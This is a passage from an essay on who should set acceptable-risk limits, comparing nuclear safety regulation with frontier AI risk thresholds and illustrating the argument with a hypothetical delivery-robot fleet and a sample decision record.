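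A public body is therefore the best choice to set the ceiling, although it is slow, because it is the only one of the four that can bind every operator and is accountable to the people at risk. Specialists can still estimate the risk, residents can object and ask for individual protection, and the company can adopt a budget tighter than the ceiling whenever it finds one.

### How existing limits gained their authority

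British and American nuclear regulators both reached their published figures in roughly this way. Layfield's recommendation after the Sizewell B inquiry led HSE to publish its reasoning. Because HSE had stated its limit on risk to the public, Michael Barnes had a specific figure to challenge at the later Hinkley Point inquiry and could argue for a stricter one.

The process still fell short of a decision by the public. Parliament never voted on the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. By HSE's own account, its limits came from deliberation and negotiation. Its figure for large accidents goes back to ministers' judgement about Canvey Island. The figures have some authority because officials had to defend them in public, but that doesn't show that the public would have chosen them.

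The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted more widely before it adopted its safety goals. It held two public workshops in 1981, then invited written comments and held four public meetings in 1982. It evaluated the goals for two years before issuing the final policy statement in 1986. The commissioners could reject any objection, so the chance to comment gave the public much less power than a right to consent would have. But the trial period is worth copying. A council could apply a provisional limit to a few robots for six months and let residents comment on what happened as well as on what the company predicted.

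### Acceptance criteria for AI models

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have more freedom than nuclear operators to decide what risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 27 countries and the EU also said they intended to define such thresholds.

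Developers set most of the thresholds in use. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually define them by capability, so a model's ability to do something dangerous triggers particular safeguards. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated some thresholds as grounds for withholding a model or stopping its development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, in their 2025 frameworks, used thresholds mainly to require stronger safeguards at each level.

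A capability threshold requires safeguards based on what a system can do, but it doesn't limit the harm the system causes. For the delivery company, an equivalent rule would be that any robot able to travel faster than 10 km/h needs a second brake. The rule is sensible because speed affects how badly a robot can hurt someone, but it doesn't cap the number of people the robots hit. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who might misuse a model. They also say that safeguards are harder to justify when developers don't connect them to a particular way people could get hurt.

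Many developers assess "marginal risk", the difference between a new model's risk and a baseline such as human performance, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if each new release is 10% riskier than the one before, the eighth will be more than twice as risky as the original baseline, even though no single step looks large. The French railway rule has the same weakness, but the problem is worse when the baseline changes several times a year.

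Companies also tend to judge each type of risk separately. A model might fall just below each of the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often don't specify whether that combination is acceptable. Adding up the risks is hard because some concern deaths and others concern money or rights. The delivery company has an easier task because it can at least combine all the injuries its robots cause into one yearly count.

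Outsiders know even less about how companies approve models for their own staff to use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some researchers suspect that companies may largely lack internal governance for these decisions. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, so a threshold that applies only at release comes too late to control the risk from that earlier use.

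The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice regulates how providers choose the number more than the number itself. Providers that follow it apply acceptance criteria to the serious risks their models pose and include a safety margin. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that underestimate what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider should add safeguards and reassess the risk, and may have to stop deployment or withdraw the model. A provider that goes ahead must explain why in a report.

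The code doesn't set a single maximum risk for all providers. Providers can express their estimates in different ways, such as a label like "moderate" or a range of probabilities combined with a range of financial damage. Two companies could both call a risk moderate while accepting very different chances of a disaster. The reports improve on unexplained decisions because they give regulators something to question, but each provider still initially chooses how much risk to accept.

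Raman and colleagues argue that industry can't make this choice alone, because attitudes to risk differ between institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They want regulators to establish how much harm society will accept and developers to show that their models stay below that level. They also recommend a wide margin. For example, if the danger is that a model could match human experts in some hazardous field, the threshold could be halfway to expert level.

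In one survey, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment immediately when the model crosses such a threshold. The survey is useful evidence that specialists don't regard outside control as impractical, but weaker evidence about who has the right to decide, because AI experts have no more authority on that question than anyone else. The argument about differences between countries also counts against having national regulators set thresholds, since people all over the world may use or be harmed by a model that one government has approved.

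Raman and colleagues are more specific about who should set the thresholds than about what the thresholds should be. One of their examples is a significant increase in the spread of misinformation, "with an increased reach rate of x%". They deliberately leave the final red lines to policymakers and developers. This is consistent with their view that a small group of researchers shouldn't make the choice, but a regulator would still need a basis for choosing x.

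### Have developers weakened established limits?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that because governments haven't agreed on tolerable risks for AI, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision. They say these groups use fears of an arms race with China, or of human extinction, to justify adopting AI quickly in defence and critical infrastructure. The groups also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", more loosely, which Khlaaf and West think lets systems that would fail established standards appear to meet them.

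Feakins and colleagues offer some support for the complaint about terminology. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers build a safety case throughout a system's life, starting with its design. The researchers found that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment, when a developer argues that a model is safe because tests haven't revealed a serious problem. They compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash during testing. One published example gave evidence for the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omitted the argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

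However, Feakins and colleagues blame a misunderstanding of safety engineering rather than an effort to lower standards. Their explanation fits the same facts without assuming a motive, and it suggests that closer work with safety engineers could fix much of the problem. They also think the tests AI researchers have developed could form an important part of a proper safety case.

A developer could also reply that no established limit existed for a general-purpose model. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to a particular kind of failure in an aircraft with a known use. Nobody has a comparable accident record for a model that both writes software and answers medical questions. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds avoid some of the uncertainty in estimating how likely a disaster is, although they consider capability an imperfect proxy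 for risk.

This reply is reasonable for a chatbot, but not for a model installed in a weapon or a power station. Those systems already have safety standards, and Khlaaf and West are right that adding an AI model is no reason to relax them. Similarly, if the delivery company replaced its robots' emergency brake with a language model, the council should demand the same reliability as before.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing about history. They describe American safety limits as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation, but some well-known figures were not set that way. Regulators divided aviation's tolerated risk by an arbitrary 100 possible failures, and in Britain HSE never derived the tenfold difference between its risk limits for workers and the public. Starr did more than quantify risks, since he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 deaths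 per person per year. An elected government could have rejected his recommendation. But experts shaped the older limits too, and it would be unfair to require a more purely democratic process for AI than any other industry has had.

The lack of a perfect precedent doesn't help the developers' case much. A more important difference is that they sell the systems their thresholds apply to, whereas HSE did not sell electricity from the reactors it regulated.

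### A record of the decision

Whoever sets a limit should leave a record that lets other people check it, challenge it and notice when it has gone out of date. The example below is for the delivery fleet, and all its details are invented. It assumes that the company has moved its main route, so that the newspaper seller now meets robots 15 times as often as the average resident. Keeping her yearly risk of death below 1 in a million then allows

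$$\frac{50{,}000\times10^{-6}}{15\times10^{-5}}\approx333$$

contacts a year, which the council rounds down to 330.

| Entry | Example for the delivery fleet |
|---|---|
| Limit | 330 contacts a year for the whole fleet, or 0.00011 per trip at 3 million trips |
| Owner | The council's transport committee sets the limit, and a named company director is responsible for meeting it |
| Basis | A yearly risk of death below 1 in a million for the most exposed resident, assuming one death per 100,000 contacts |
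| Evidence | Trip records and impact tests, with the confidence level and the definition of a contact |
| People exposed | All 50,000 residents, especially the newspaper seller and children near the school |
| Who benefits | The company and its customers, including some people who can't easily leave home |
| Dissent | The newspaper seller objects that she never uses the service, and one engineer doubts the assumed death rate |
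| Review date | In 12 months, or sooner after a serious injury, a faster robot, a new district or a 10% rise in trips |
| Who may change it | The company may tighten the limit at any time, but only the committee may loosen it |

Residents should be able to identify the person or body that sets the limit. The council and the company also need separate roles, because if one manager both chose the limit and had to meet it, the easiest way to succeed would be to raise it.

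Listing the people exposed to the risk beside those who benefit makes Hansson's criterion easier to apply. In this example, the newspaper seller bears 15 times the average risk and gets nothing in return, which the committee could not see from the average of 0.00011 contacts per trip alone. The committee might still approve the robots, but it would have to explain why or ask the company to find a better route.

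The committee should record objections and its reasons for overruling them. The engineer's doubt is especially important because the limit depends directly on the death rate. If one contact in 50,000 is fatal, the fleet should make no more than about 166 contacts a year, which even the company's best robots can't achieve. With the objection on file, the committee can see which assumption to check when new injury data arrive, even if the engineer has left the company by then.

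A fixed review date helps keep the committee from forgetting to review the limit, and the other triggers let it respond to changes that can't wait a year. The committee should also consider whether the limit is too strict. If customers who can't leave home lose a service they depend on, and the robots turn out to be less dangerous than expected, the committee should be willing to loosen the limit after publishing its reasons and hearing from the people who would face more risk.

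The company must also make sure its software matches the record. In many training programs, an engineer can change d by editing one line, so the company should restrict access to that line and log every change. The company could also loosen the limit without changing d. If it stopped counting contacts with coats or bags, or recorded several bumps on one trip as a single contact, the robots could hit more people while the recorded count stayed below 330. Changing the definition of a contact should therefore require the same approval as changing the number.
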